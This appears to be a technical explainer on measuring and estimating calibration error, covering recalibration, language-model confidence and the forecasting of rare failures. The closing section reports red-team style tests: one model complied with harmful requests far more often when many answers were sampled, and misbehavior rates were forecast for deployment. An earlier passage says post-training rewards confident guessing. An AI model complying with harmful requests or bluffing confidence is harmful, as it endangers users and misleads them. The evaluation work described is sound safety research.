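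### Measuring something other than ECE

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, propose measuring how far a model is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one:

distance from calibration = the smallest possible average of |f(X) − g(X)| over all perfectly calibrated models g.

The distance from a model to the nearest calibrated model is never more than the ECE. This is because replacing every prediction with the true frequency at that prediction gives a calibrated model, and the average change is exactly the ECE. Another calibrated model may be much closer.

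Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error instead, which is the largest total error over any interval of predictions:

cutoff error = the largest value of | E[ (Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) in I} ] | over all intervals I.

In the made-up test of 1,000 patients from the first section, the three bins had signed errors, weighted by bin size, of +0.006, −0.015 and −0.012. If each bin is treated as a single prediction, the worst interval covers the upper two bins, so the cutoff error is 0.027 and the ECE is 0.033. The cutoff error is never larger than the ECE, because errors of opposite sign within an interval cancel.

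Estimating the cutoff error needs no assumption about the curve. The analyst finds the worst interval in the sample, and the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n for every model and distribution. The proven margin is wide, at 0.22 for 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, but typical noise is much smaller. The running total of a calibrated model's residuals over the sorted cases is a random walk, and the worst interval lies between the walk's highest and lowest points. With 10,000 cases and an outcome variance of 0.16, the expected estimate for such a model is about 0.006, half its expected 15-bin ECE.

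### What each measure implies for decisions

Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast reaches a threshold τ. Acting needlessly costs τ, failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − τ, and correct decisions cost nothing. With these costs, acting is right when the true frequency is at least τ. Rossellini and colleagues give two bounds on how much the person loses by taking the forecast at face value:

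- Compared with the best possible rule based on the same forecasts, the average loss is at most the ECE.
- Compared with the best rule that keeps the order of the forecasts, so that it never acts at a lower forecast and holds back at a higher one, the average loss is at most twice the cutoff error.

The bound by ECE has a short proof. At a prediction p with true frequency q, the person makes the wrong choice only if τ lies between p and q. The mistake costs |q − τ|, which is at most |q − p|, and the average of |q − p| is the ECE. (The bound by Gopalan and Hu in the first section was twice the ECE because the costs of the two mistakes can add up to 2 there, and they add up to 1 here.)

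No such bound exists for distance from calibration, as an example from Rossellini and colleagues shows. It rains on 75% of days, and a forecaster who always gives a 0.75 chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 0.749 on every rainy day and 0.751 on every dry day. An event organizer cancels when the forecast is at least 0.75.

| Forecast | ECE | Distance from calibration | Cutoff error | Organizer's average cost |
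|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.749 before rain, 0.751 before dry weather | 0.376 | 0.001 | 0.188 | 0.375 |

With the second forecast, the organizer cancels on every dry day and goes ahead on every wet one. Reversing the rule would reduce the loss to zero, so the avoidable loss is 0.375, almost equal to the ECE bound of 0.376. Among rules that keep the order, the best alternative is to treat all days alike, with a loss of 0.1875. The avoidable loss is then also 0.1875, within the same bound.

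Distance from calibration barely changes between the two forecasts. That is reasonable for an organizer with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.9, who would act the same way on both and incur the same loss. Only someone whose threshold lies between the two values is worse off. The ECE is large regardless of the threshold because the second forecast contains perfect information about the weather that nobody is using.

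A binned estimate may miss all this, depending on the number of bins. With ten equal-width bins, 0.749 and 0.751 fall in the same bin and the estimated error is 0.0005, but with 20 they fall in different bins and the estimate is 0.376.

### How hard distance from calibration is to measure

Only an approximation to the distance from calibration can be estimated from data, although Rossellini and colleagues describe the distance itself as estimable. The distance depends on which inputs a model could tell apart, and the usual test data contain only predictions and outcomes.

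For example, suppose a model gives half of all patients a probability of 0.45 and the other half 0.55, but half of the patients in each group are ill. If nothing in the records distinguishes patients within a group, the nearest calibrated model gives everyone 0.5, and the distance is 0.05. Suppose instead that the records reveal who is ill. We can then get a calibrated model by moving 2.5% of all patients, all of them ill, from the low group to the high one, and equally many healthy patients the other way. The low group is now 45% ill and the high group 55%. The move changes 5% of the predictions by 0.10 each, so the distance is at most 0.005, even though the original model's predictions and the outcomes are the same as in the first case.

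Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can approximate the distance with less than roughly this quadratic uncertainty. They also show that smooth calibration error achieves this limit. It is the largest average of the residuals when each is multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies gradually with the prediction. About 1/ε² cases are enough to estimate it to within ε, up to a constant factor.

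A less ambitious goal is to estimate the upper distance, meaning the largest distance from calibration compatible with the predictions and outcomes. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that estimating this to better than a quadratic factor takes a sample that grows with the number of distinct predictions, which has no limit for continuous outputs.

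The other option is to use the inputs as well. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard even when the distribution is fully known, so almost certainly no efficient method works in general. Approximations are feasible for small problems, but the number of samples needed to estimate the distance to within ε is at least proportional to √N/ε, where N is the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible patient records and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of a hundred million cases.

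Qiao finds a one-sided estimate that doesn't depend on N. With about 1/ε³ cases, the distance computed on the sample is unlikely to exceed the true distance by more than ε. The estimate can show that a model is far from calibrated, but it cannot certify that a model is close to calibrated.

### Whether to keep ECE

Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a calibration measure: it should guarantee good decisions, be easy to estimate, change little when the predictions change little, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. In their assessment, ECE has only the first, and no known measure has all four.

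Błasiok and colleagues make the strongest case against ECE. They argue that it is likely to greatly overstate a neural network's distance from calibration, because the network may give every person in the population a different prediction. The observed frequency for each prediction is then a single person's outcome. If a model gave each person a different probability very close to 0.5, for an event that is in effect a coin flip, its ECE over that population would be about 0.5. Any finite population with unique predictions has the same structure as the trillion-cell example.

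People who still use ECE can cite the rain forecast, where decisions were bad even though the distance from calibration was tiny. Rossellini and colleagues also simulated 100 forecasting problems in which a simple model was wrong to varying degrees. Low ECE and low cutoff error were associated with low avoidable losses, while the relationship between distance from calibration and avoidable losses was noisy and sometimes negligible.

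Adding noise to the forecasts can repair this weakness. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* extends an earlier proof that, after suitable noise, the excess loss compared with nearby calibrated forecasts is at most proportional to the square root of the smooth calibration error. If the organizer adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to the second rain forecast, the average cost falls from 0.375 to 0.191, close to the cost with the constant forecast. But the square root makes the guarantee weak, since a smooth calibration error of 0.01 allows an excess loss of around 0.1.

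The bound by ECE is also less useful than it appears, because it compares the user with someone who knows the true frequency at every prediction. In the world of a trillion cells, that person gets every case right, but nobody could learn the rule from any realistic amount of data. In practice, the loss that matters is relative to rules that people could learn. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows which families of rules allow this loss to be estimated. Estimation is possible if the rules keep the order of the forecasts, or if they switch between acting and not acting only a limited number of times. It is impossible if they include every correction that varies gradually with the prediction, because even a gentle curve can cross a threshold any number of times.

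This favors cutoff error for decisions that depend on a threshold, unless there is good reason to think the calibration curve is smooth. In that case, ECE can be estimated and gives the stronger guarantee. Someone who already knows the threshold and the loss from each kind of error may need neither measure. A hospital that treats patients at a predicted risk of 0.2 can use its test data to compare the average loss under that rule with the loss under cutoffs of 0.15 or 0.25. For patients from the same source, the only uncertainty is sampling error.

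## What finite training and recalibration data do to calibration

So far the model was fixed, and a small sample could only distort the measurement of its calibration error. But developers also fit the model to a finite sample, and the noise in that sample gets into its predictions and raises the population calibration error.

### Calibrated on the training sample, overconfident on fresh data

Suppose a hospital's model sorts patients into 1,000 groups and uses the share of each group's training patients who were ill as its prediction for that group. The true risk is 0.3 in every group, but the developers don't know this. If each group has ten training patients, some groups will happen to have one ill patient and others six, so the model will predict 0.1 for some and 0.6 for others.

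This model is perfectly calibrated on the training sample, because exactly 60% of the training patients with a prediction of 0.6 were ill. Among new patients with that prediction, only 30% will be ill.

| Training patients per group | ECE on the training sample | Population ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.04 |

With one training patient per group, the model always predicts a probability of 0 or 1. It is wrong about 42% of new patients, and because it is fully confident every time, its ECE equals its error rate.

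Large neural networks can fit their training data very closely. Developers usually train them to minimize log loss on that data. If a network's 80% predictions came true only 70% of the time in the training data, lowering them would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove such errors. But fitting chance patterns in the data also reduces the loss. Once an image classifier labels every training image correctly, training reduces the loss further mainly by pushing its confidence toward 100%. Its confidence on new images then rises too, including on the ones it gets wrong.

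Carrell and colleagues, who introduced the term calibration generalization gap, studied this with 5 million small synthetic training images that a generative model had produced and another network had labeled. Some networks learned to tell cars from trucks by going through the same 10,000 images 100 times. Others trained for just as long but got new images in every round.

The test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 when training used new images, but depended on how long training lasted when images were reused. In one network, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images for roughly the first 1,000 batches, although the test error was above 20% early on. After that, the training ECE went to zero while the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error rate, as in the hospital example with one patient per group. The finished network was more accurate than the half-trained one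 but much worse calibrated.

The training ECE was near zero for every network design and sample size tested. The calibration generalization gap never exceeded the ordinary generalization gap, which is the error rate on fresh data minus the error rate on training data. If a network misclassifies 1% of its training images and 6% of fresh ones, this pattern suggests that its ECE is at most about 0.05 higher on fresh images.

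Carrell and colleagues present this as an empirical pattern that doesn't always hold, and the hospital's model is a counterexample. With ten patients per group, if the hospital classes patients as ill when their prediction is above 0.5, it is wrong about 29% of training patients and 32% of fresh ones. That is a gap of 0.03, but the ECE gap is 0.11. Noise that moves a prediction from 0.3 to 0.1 damages calibration without changing the classification. Similar training and test accuracy is therefore encouraging, but it can't replace measuring calibration directly on held-out data.

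There is also a proven limit, though a much looser one. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, consider yes-or-no outcomes and a test sample as large as the training sample. They bound the average difference between the measured ECEs on the two samples by

√(8 × (I + B × ln 2) / n),

where n is the number of training cases, B the number of bins, and I a measure of how much the ECE values reveal about which cases the model trained on. Even if I is zero, 10,000 cases and 15 bins give a bound of 0.09.

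### Overconfidence in logistic regression

A model can be overconfident even if it has the right form and hasn't memorized its data. Logistic regression multiplies each of a patient's d features by a weight, adds the results to get a score t, and predicts the probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Suppose the true risk has exactly this form and the developers estimate the weights from n cases by maximum likelihood, with no penalty on large weights.

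*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) shows that five or ten cases per feature, which people often consider enough, are too few to estimate the weights reliably. The fitted weights are too large on average, and chance correlations in the sample add random errors to them. In an example with 4,000 cases and 800 features, where most true risks lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the fitted weights average about 1.5 times their true size.

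Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, derive what this does to calibration. If the features are independent and normally distributed, then

true frequency at fitted score t = average of σ(s × t + τ × Z),

where Z is a standard normal variable, s corrects for the exaggerated scores, and τ is the spread of true scores among patients with the same fitted score. The example with 800 features has s = 0.476 and τ = 1.20. For a patient with a prediction of 0.90:

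1. The fitted score is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.
2. The average true score of such patients is 0.476 × 2.20 = 1.05, which corresponds to a risk of 0.74.
3. Their true scores vary around 1.05. Since σ flattens out near 1, a score above the average raises the risk by less than an equally large deviation below the average lowers it. The average risk is therefore only 0.69.

Halving the number of features helps a lot but does not solve the problem:

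| Features | Cases per feature | Fitted weights, relative to true ones | True frequency at a prediction of 0.90 | Population ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

Textbook theory does not predict this overconfidence because it keeps the number of features fixed while the number of cases grows, which makes the error at a given prediction about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues let both numbers grow in proportion and prove that every prediction above 0.5 is too high and every prediction below 0.5 is too low. The error is roughly proportional to the ratio of features to cases (d/n) when that ratio is small. If a hospital doubles its sample, the error therefore roughly halves if it keeps the same features, but its model stays just as overconfident if it also records twice as many features per patient.

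Simulations with only 100 features match the theory almost exactly. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features each and found that the model was overconfident. They then replaced the labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model, which guaranteed that the logistic form was correct, and the overconfidence got worse. Sur and Candès found that weights are inflated in the same way when features take only the values 0, 1 and 2, as in genetic data. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-Dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the result to correlated normal features.

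Such models are often overconfident, but not always. Bai and colleagues construct a different S-shaped curve for which the fitted model is slightly underconfident at predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Regularization is a more useful exception. It penalizes large weights during fitting and generally reduces the calibration error, but the penalty that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

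### Why base language models should be calibrated

A base language model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. Training uses most of that text only once, so it resembles the runs with new images. The model predicts each passage before it can memorize it, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text and the calibration generalization gap should be small.

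*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains why log loss favors calibration. Minimizing the average log loss is equivalent to minimizing the divergence between the model's distribution and the data's. If the training text represents the task well, the model's probabilities should match real frequencies.

Image classifiers are usually trained to minimize log loss too, and some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate, so they often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise.

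This accounts for calibration of the next token, which is enough for multiple-choice questions. For free-text answers, what matters is the probability of an answer's meaning, summed over all the ways to phrase it. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models should often be calibrated in this sense as well:

1. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favorite answer but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting probability away from every phrasing of that answer, until they add up to 60%, would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment helps.
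2. Pretraining probably finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn.
3. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to make this adjustment from the first token onward. That is easy only if the network can compute from the question alone how likely it is to end up with each answer.

Only the equivalence in step 1 has a full proof. The other steps rest on proofs of weaker claims and on experiments.

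The argument has two testable consequences. Chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, should often be miscalibrated, because the network can't predict the result of a long calculation before writing it out. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training that doesn't use log loss, such as reinforcement learning to produce answers people prefer.

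Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers per question and used the most common answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence.

| Model | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A word, phrase or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
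| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident on math |
| Post-trained | A word, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | Underconfident on grade-school math, overconfident on harder math |

The underconfidence comes from defining confidence as the share of reasoning chains that reach the most common answer. If 60% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong answers, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 0.6. If this happened on every question, accuracy would be 100% and the ECE would be 0.4.

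Among base models that answered directly, larger or more accurate ones were no better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the usual log loss were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

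They also tested step 3 by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Across base models of five sizes and three styles of answer, the models whose answers were easier for the add-on to predict were better calibrated. This check doesn't require correct answers, so it is attractive where labels are scarce, but so far the evidence comes from one family of models on grade-school math.

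The good results for base models apply to questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect them to hold, for example, on a test built from common misconceptions. The confidences also depend on how many answers the user samples. A confidence of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.065 with 50 samples and 0.2 with five. This noise makes confidences too extreme, as small training groups did at the hospital.

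*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that post-training with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback damages calibration, even when it improves accuracy. One reason it gives is that most benchmarks award zero points for both wrong answers and "I don't know", so optimizing for them encourages confident guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct.

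*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) links larger budgets for chain-of-thought reasoning to overconfidence. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the underconfidence in the table, because it concerns probabilities that models state in words, which can differ from the share of sampled answers that agree.

Developers can also try to make calibration part of the training objective. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes sampling several answers to each question during reinforcement learning. Correct answers are rewarded for agreeing with the others, and incorrect ones for disagreeing. A model trained this way should give consistent answers mainly when it is right.

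Most people use post-trained models, so the good calibration of base models is weak evidence that the confidences they see will be well calibrated. Users need calibration measured on the post-trained model, with the same style of answer and the same way of computing confidence as in their own use.

### How much data recalibration takes

Recalibration can correct much of this overconfidence, but the recalibration function also has to come from a finite sample. Kumar and colleagues compare three approaches:

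- Scaling methods fit a smooth curve with a few parameters. Examples are temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters.
- Histogram binning sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin.
- Their own method, the scaling-binning calibrator, fits a curve first and then replaces each value of the curve with the average value in its bin.

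The table gives the order of magnitude of the sample size needed to reach a root-mean-square calibration error of e with B bins. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between methods is meaningful.

| Method | Cases needed | With e = 0.02 and B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1/e² | 2,500 |
| Histogram binning | B/e² | 250,000 |
| Scaling-binning | B + 1/e² | 2,600 |

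Histogram binning needs many cases because it estimates each bin's frequency separately. Each estimate is the average of n/B outcomes, so its error has variance v × B/n, where v is again the variance of the outcome given the prediction. Reaching an error of e therefore takes about v × B/e² cases, which is 40,000 for v = 0.16 and the values in the table.

The scaling-binning calibrator avoids most of this sampling error because it averages the fitted curve's values in each bin instead of the outcomes. Suppose a bin holds ten cases and the curve runs from 0.28 to 0.32 across it. The average of ten yes-or-no outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the average of ten curve values has a standard deviation of about 0.004. The calibrator uses the outcomes only to fit the curve, which has few parameters and is fitted to the whole fitting sample.

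Scaling calibrates well with little data only if some curve in the chosen family fits well. If the best curve has an error of 0.03, more data will not reduce a scaling method's error below 0.03. The scaling-binning calibrator also depends on the curve, but binning can cancel some of the curve's errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the calibrator's squared error is at most twice that of the best curve, plus e². Because the calibrator outputs only B different values, users can also check its calibration without assuming smoothness.

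In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 recalibration images and 100 bins per class, the scaling-binning calibrator had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, its error for the top answer was about a fifth of histogram binning's. The advantage was largest with many bins.

### Choosing the number of bins

Histogram binning is still attractive when the shape of the correction is unknown. Using fewer bins makes each frequency more reliable but erases real differences between patients in the same bin. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) combines both effects in one measure, the average squared distance between the recalibrated prediction and the true frequency at the original prediction. This equals the squared calibration error plus the loss of discrimination.

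With B equal-mass bins, they prove that the total is at most of order B/n + 1/B², ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises and doesn't jump between neighboring predictions. The best number of bins is then of order n^(1/3), and the total shrinks like n^(−2/3).

A simple case shows what the constants might look like. Suppose the true frequencies are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

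1. The average variance of the outcome is 1/6, so noise contributes B/(6n).
2. Each bin covers a range of true frequencies of width 1/B. Treating them all alike costs 1/(12B²), the variance of a uniform distribution of that width.
3. The sum is smallest when B³ = n.

This gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases, with a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.04, and 20 bins for 8,000 cases, with an error of about 0.02. Halving the error takes eight times as much data because the number of bins grows too. With a fixed number of bins, four times as much data would halve the error, but no amount of data would recover the discrimination lost to binning.

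By the same measure, Sun, Song and Hero find that the scaling-binning calibrator improves faster than histogram binning, at a rate of roughly 1/n, if its family of curves contains the right one. Otherwise, histogram binning eventually does better as the sample grows. This favors scaling-binning for samples of a few hundred or a few thousand cases, unless a reliability diagram shows a shape that its curves clearly can't fit.

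### Why the recalibration sample cannot serve as the test sample

After histogram binning, the prediction in each bin equals the observed frequency in the recalibration sample, so the ECE measured on that sample with the same bins is exactly zero, however small the sample is. With 1,000 cases, 15 bins and v = 0.16, the population ECE is still about 0.039. An uncorrected estimate on another 1,000 cases would average about 0.055 because it includes the noise of both samples.

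Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it adapts to the sample much less, but the measurement is still slightly biased in its favor. Trying several recalibration methods and reporting the lowest test ECE causes a similar problem, because the lowest value will be partly due to chance. Measuring the chosen method's ECE on a separate final test sample avoids this.

Recalibrating on the training sample, which is usually the largest one available, does not help if the network has memorized it. The network's confidence and accuracy on those data are both close to 100%, so there is almost no calibration error on them to correct.

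Futami and Fujisawa show that reuse can work when the network generalizes well. They compared histogram binning on the full training sample with histogram binning on a separate sample of only 100 cases:

| Task and training method | Calibration gap, separate sample | Calibration gap, reused training sample |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, standard training | 0.0085 | 0.0058 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0139 | 0.0197 |
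| CIFAR-10, training with added noise | 0.0109 | 0.0089 |

Reusing training data for recalibration worsened calibration for the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, but not for the one trained with random noise, which limits memorization. The improvements from reuse are only 0.002 to 0.003, and a separate sample of 100 cases is a weak baseline. A developer with a thousand or more labeled cases to spare has little reason to risk reusing training data.

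## Deciding whether the estimation gap can be ignored

The estimation gap matters only if it could change what someone does with the model. Assume for now that the cases in deployment come from the source distribution, so that the shift gap is zero. A user can then judge the estimation gap in four steps:

1. Fix the decision and its tolerance, which is how far the true frequency can be from the predicted probability before the decision becomes a bad one.
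2. Find the range of scores that triggers the decision.
3. Count the labeled test cases in that range and work out how often the event happened among them.
4. Calculate the uncertainty of that frequency and compare it with the tolerance.

If the range holds m cases and the event happened in a fraction q of them, then

uncertainty ≈ 2 × √(q(1 − q)/m),

and the true frequency lies within this distance of q with about 95% confidence.

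Suppose a hospital orders a scan for every patient with a predicted risk of at least 0.2. The scan would still be worthwhile at a true risk of 0.15, so the tolerance is 5 points. In the test data, 600 patients have predictions between 0.18 and 0.22, and 19% of them were ill. The uncertainty is 3.2 points, so the true frequency is probably between 15.8% and 22.2%. That range is above 15%, so the hospital can keep its rule. With only 150 such patients, the uncertainty would be 6.4 points and the hospital couldn't tell whether the scans were worthwhile. If the whole interval were below 15%, the model would need recalibration.

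The hospital looks at a narrow band around 0.2 because an error there could change the decision. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.7 and a true risk of 0.6 gets the scan either way. To find out whether the scans are worthwhile overall, the hospital should include every patient with a predicted risk above 0.2. In both cases, it should choose the range before looking at the outcomes, because the worst-looking range in any data set looks bad partly by chance.

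Turning the formula around gives the number of cases the range must hold for the uncertainty to equal the tolerance:

| True frequency | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 2 points | Tolerance of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 256 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 144 | 900 | 3,600 |

These are minimums, since they leave no room for any actual miscalibration.

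### A case where the gap is negligible

With 100,000 test cases and 15 equal-mass bins, each bin holds about 6,700 cases, and the uncertainty at two standard deviations is at most 1.2 points. Checking all 15 bins requires a wider margin, because even a perfectly calibrated model has roughly even odds of at least one bin falling outside its 95% interval. Three standard deviations, or 1.8 points, is wide enough. If the decision tolerates an error of 5 points and no bin shows an error above 3, the user can ignore sampling noise.

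Errors could still cancel inside a bin, but the user has enough data to check with more bins. With 30 bins, three standard deviations come to 2.6 points, still well below the tolerance. The overall ECE is even more precise. With 15 bins, noise adds less than 0.005 to it on average, too little to affect most decisions.

### Few cases in the range that matters

Suppose an insurer wants to approve claims without human review when a model gives a probability near 0.9 that the claim is valid. Of the insurer's 5,000 test cases, only 2%, or 100 cases, score near 0.9. If 90 of those 100 claims were valid, the margin of error (two standard errors) is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.06. The true share of valid claims could therefore be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, which means that between 4% and 16% of the claims approved this way could be invalid.

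The overall ECE would barely reflect an error in these claims. If only 80% of them were valid, the error of 10 points would add 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 to the ECE. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 cases, but that figure also applies to errors across the whole range of scores, so the number of cases needed for a narrow range has to be worked out separately.

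Reducing the uncertainty to 2 points takes 900 cases near 0.9. Only 2% of cases fall in that range, so the insurer would need 45,000 test cases if it labeled claims at random. But scoring a claim is cheap, while finding out whether it was valid is usually expensive. The insurer can score 40,000 more claims and investigate only the 800 or so that score near 0.9. This doesn't bias the frequency in that range, as long as the insurer investigates all the claims there or a random selection of them.

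### Many groups

Someone who needs the probabilities to be right within groups has to count the cases in each group separately. Suppose a hospital network checks five ranges of scores in each of 20 clinics, using 5,000 cases. The average combination of clinic and range has 50 cases, and with v = 0.16 its uncertainty is 11 points. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, about five of the 100 combinations would fall outside their intervals by chance. Limits that hold for all 100 at once extend about 20 points on either side, which is too wide for most decisions.

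Unlike clinics, groups such as patients over 70, patients with diabetes and patients who live alone often overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives the number of cases needed to learn a model whose multicalibration error is at most e. This error is the largest ECE over all groups, with each group's ECE weighted by its share of the population. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning such a model takes 1/e³ cases, compared with 1/e² for calibration on average. Reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.02 therefore takes about 125 times as much data, instead of 25 times.

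The extra factor of 1/e comes from the number of frequencies the model has to learn. A model can be calibrated on average by predicting the base rate for everyone, which requires estimating only one frequency, and estimating one frequency to within e takes about 1/e² cases. The proof for multicalibration uses a population with roughly 1/e kinds of people, whose risk rises in steps from one kind to the next, and a small collection of groups for which any multicalibrated model must predict the risk of the different kinds accurately. The model therefore has to learn about 1/e frequencies, each of which takes about 1/e² cases to estimate.

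The result comes with conditions:

- It describes the worst case over collections of groups and distributions. Many real collections may need less data.
- The number of groups has to be able to grow as e shrinks. Very slow growth is enough for the lower limit, and the upper limit holds for any number of groups up to a fixed power of 1/e.
- If the number of groups is fixed, the rate stays at 1/e². G groups divide the population into at most 2^G cells, and the model can predict the observed frequency in each cell. However, ten overlapping groups can already produce 1,024 cells, so the constant may be large.

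A low multicalibration error also guarantees little about calibration in small groups, because each group's error is weighted by its size. A group with 2% of the patients can contribute at most 0.02, so an error of 0.02 is compatible with any predictions for that group. Limiting the group's ECE to 5 percentage points requires e = 0.001.

More often, the user already has a model and wants to check it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers collections of groups too large to list, such as all groups that a small decision tree could define from patient records. For a model with k distinct outputs, estimating the multicalibration error to within e takes at most about (d + k)/e² cases, again ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how rich the collection is. With k = 10, d = 20 and e = 0.02, this is on the order of 75,000 cases. If the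 model has about 1/e distinct outputs, checking it takes about as many cases as the best known methods need to learn a multicalibrated model from scratch. Even with enough data, the check may be impractical, because for some collections no efficient algorithm can find the worst group, under standard assumptions about computation.

For a few important groups, counting the cases in each group and range is simpler than applying the theory and gives a direct answer. The theory is more useful when someone wants a guarantee for every group in a large collection, but a test set of a few thousand cases is unlikely to support that guarantee.

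### Rare failures at scale

For rare failures, the tolerance may be far below one percentage point. If a system fails independently with probability p on each use, the probability of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This equals 5% when np is about 3, so after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

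If a system has no failures in 10,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. A predicted failure rate of zero would then have a calibration error of only 0.0003, but 3,000 failures may be unacceptable if each could cause serious harm. It would take 30 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the expected number is at most one in 10 million uses.

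With language models, a failure can be rare because few requests cause it or because the model seldom gives the harmful answer to a given request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. The rule of three covers both kinds of rarity only if the trials draw requests from the deployment distribution and sample answers as the deployed system would.

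OpenAI comes close to this by having an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set in advance a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehavior. Misbehavior at that rate would still occur 300 times in 10 million replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that direct evaluation loses resolution when events are rare.

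The largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, which actually occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test with no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use this to forecast risks at volumes they haven't tested:

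1. For each query in the evaluation set, estimate the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behavior.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

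Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. In terms of probabilities, it means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In this made-up example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of queries | Highest probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Evaluation |
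| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Evaluation |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 evaluation queries is likely to produce a harmful answer if asked once. But among a million queries, the developer should expect at least one that has about a 1 in 15 chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is asked.

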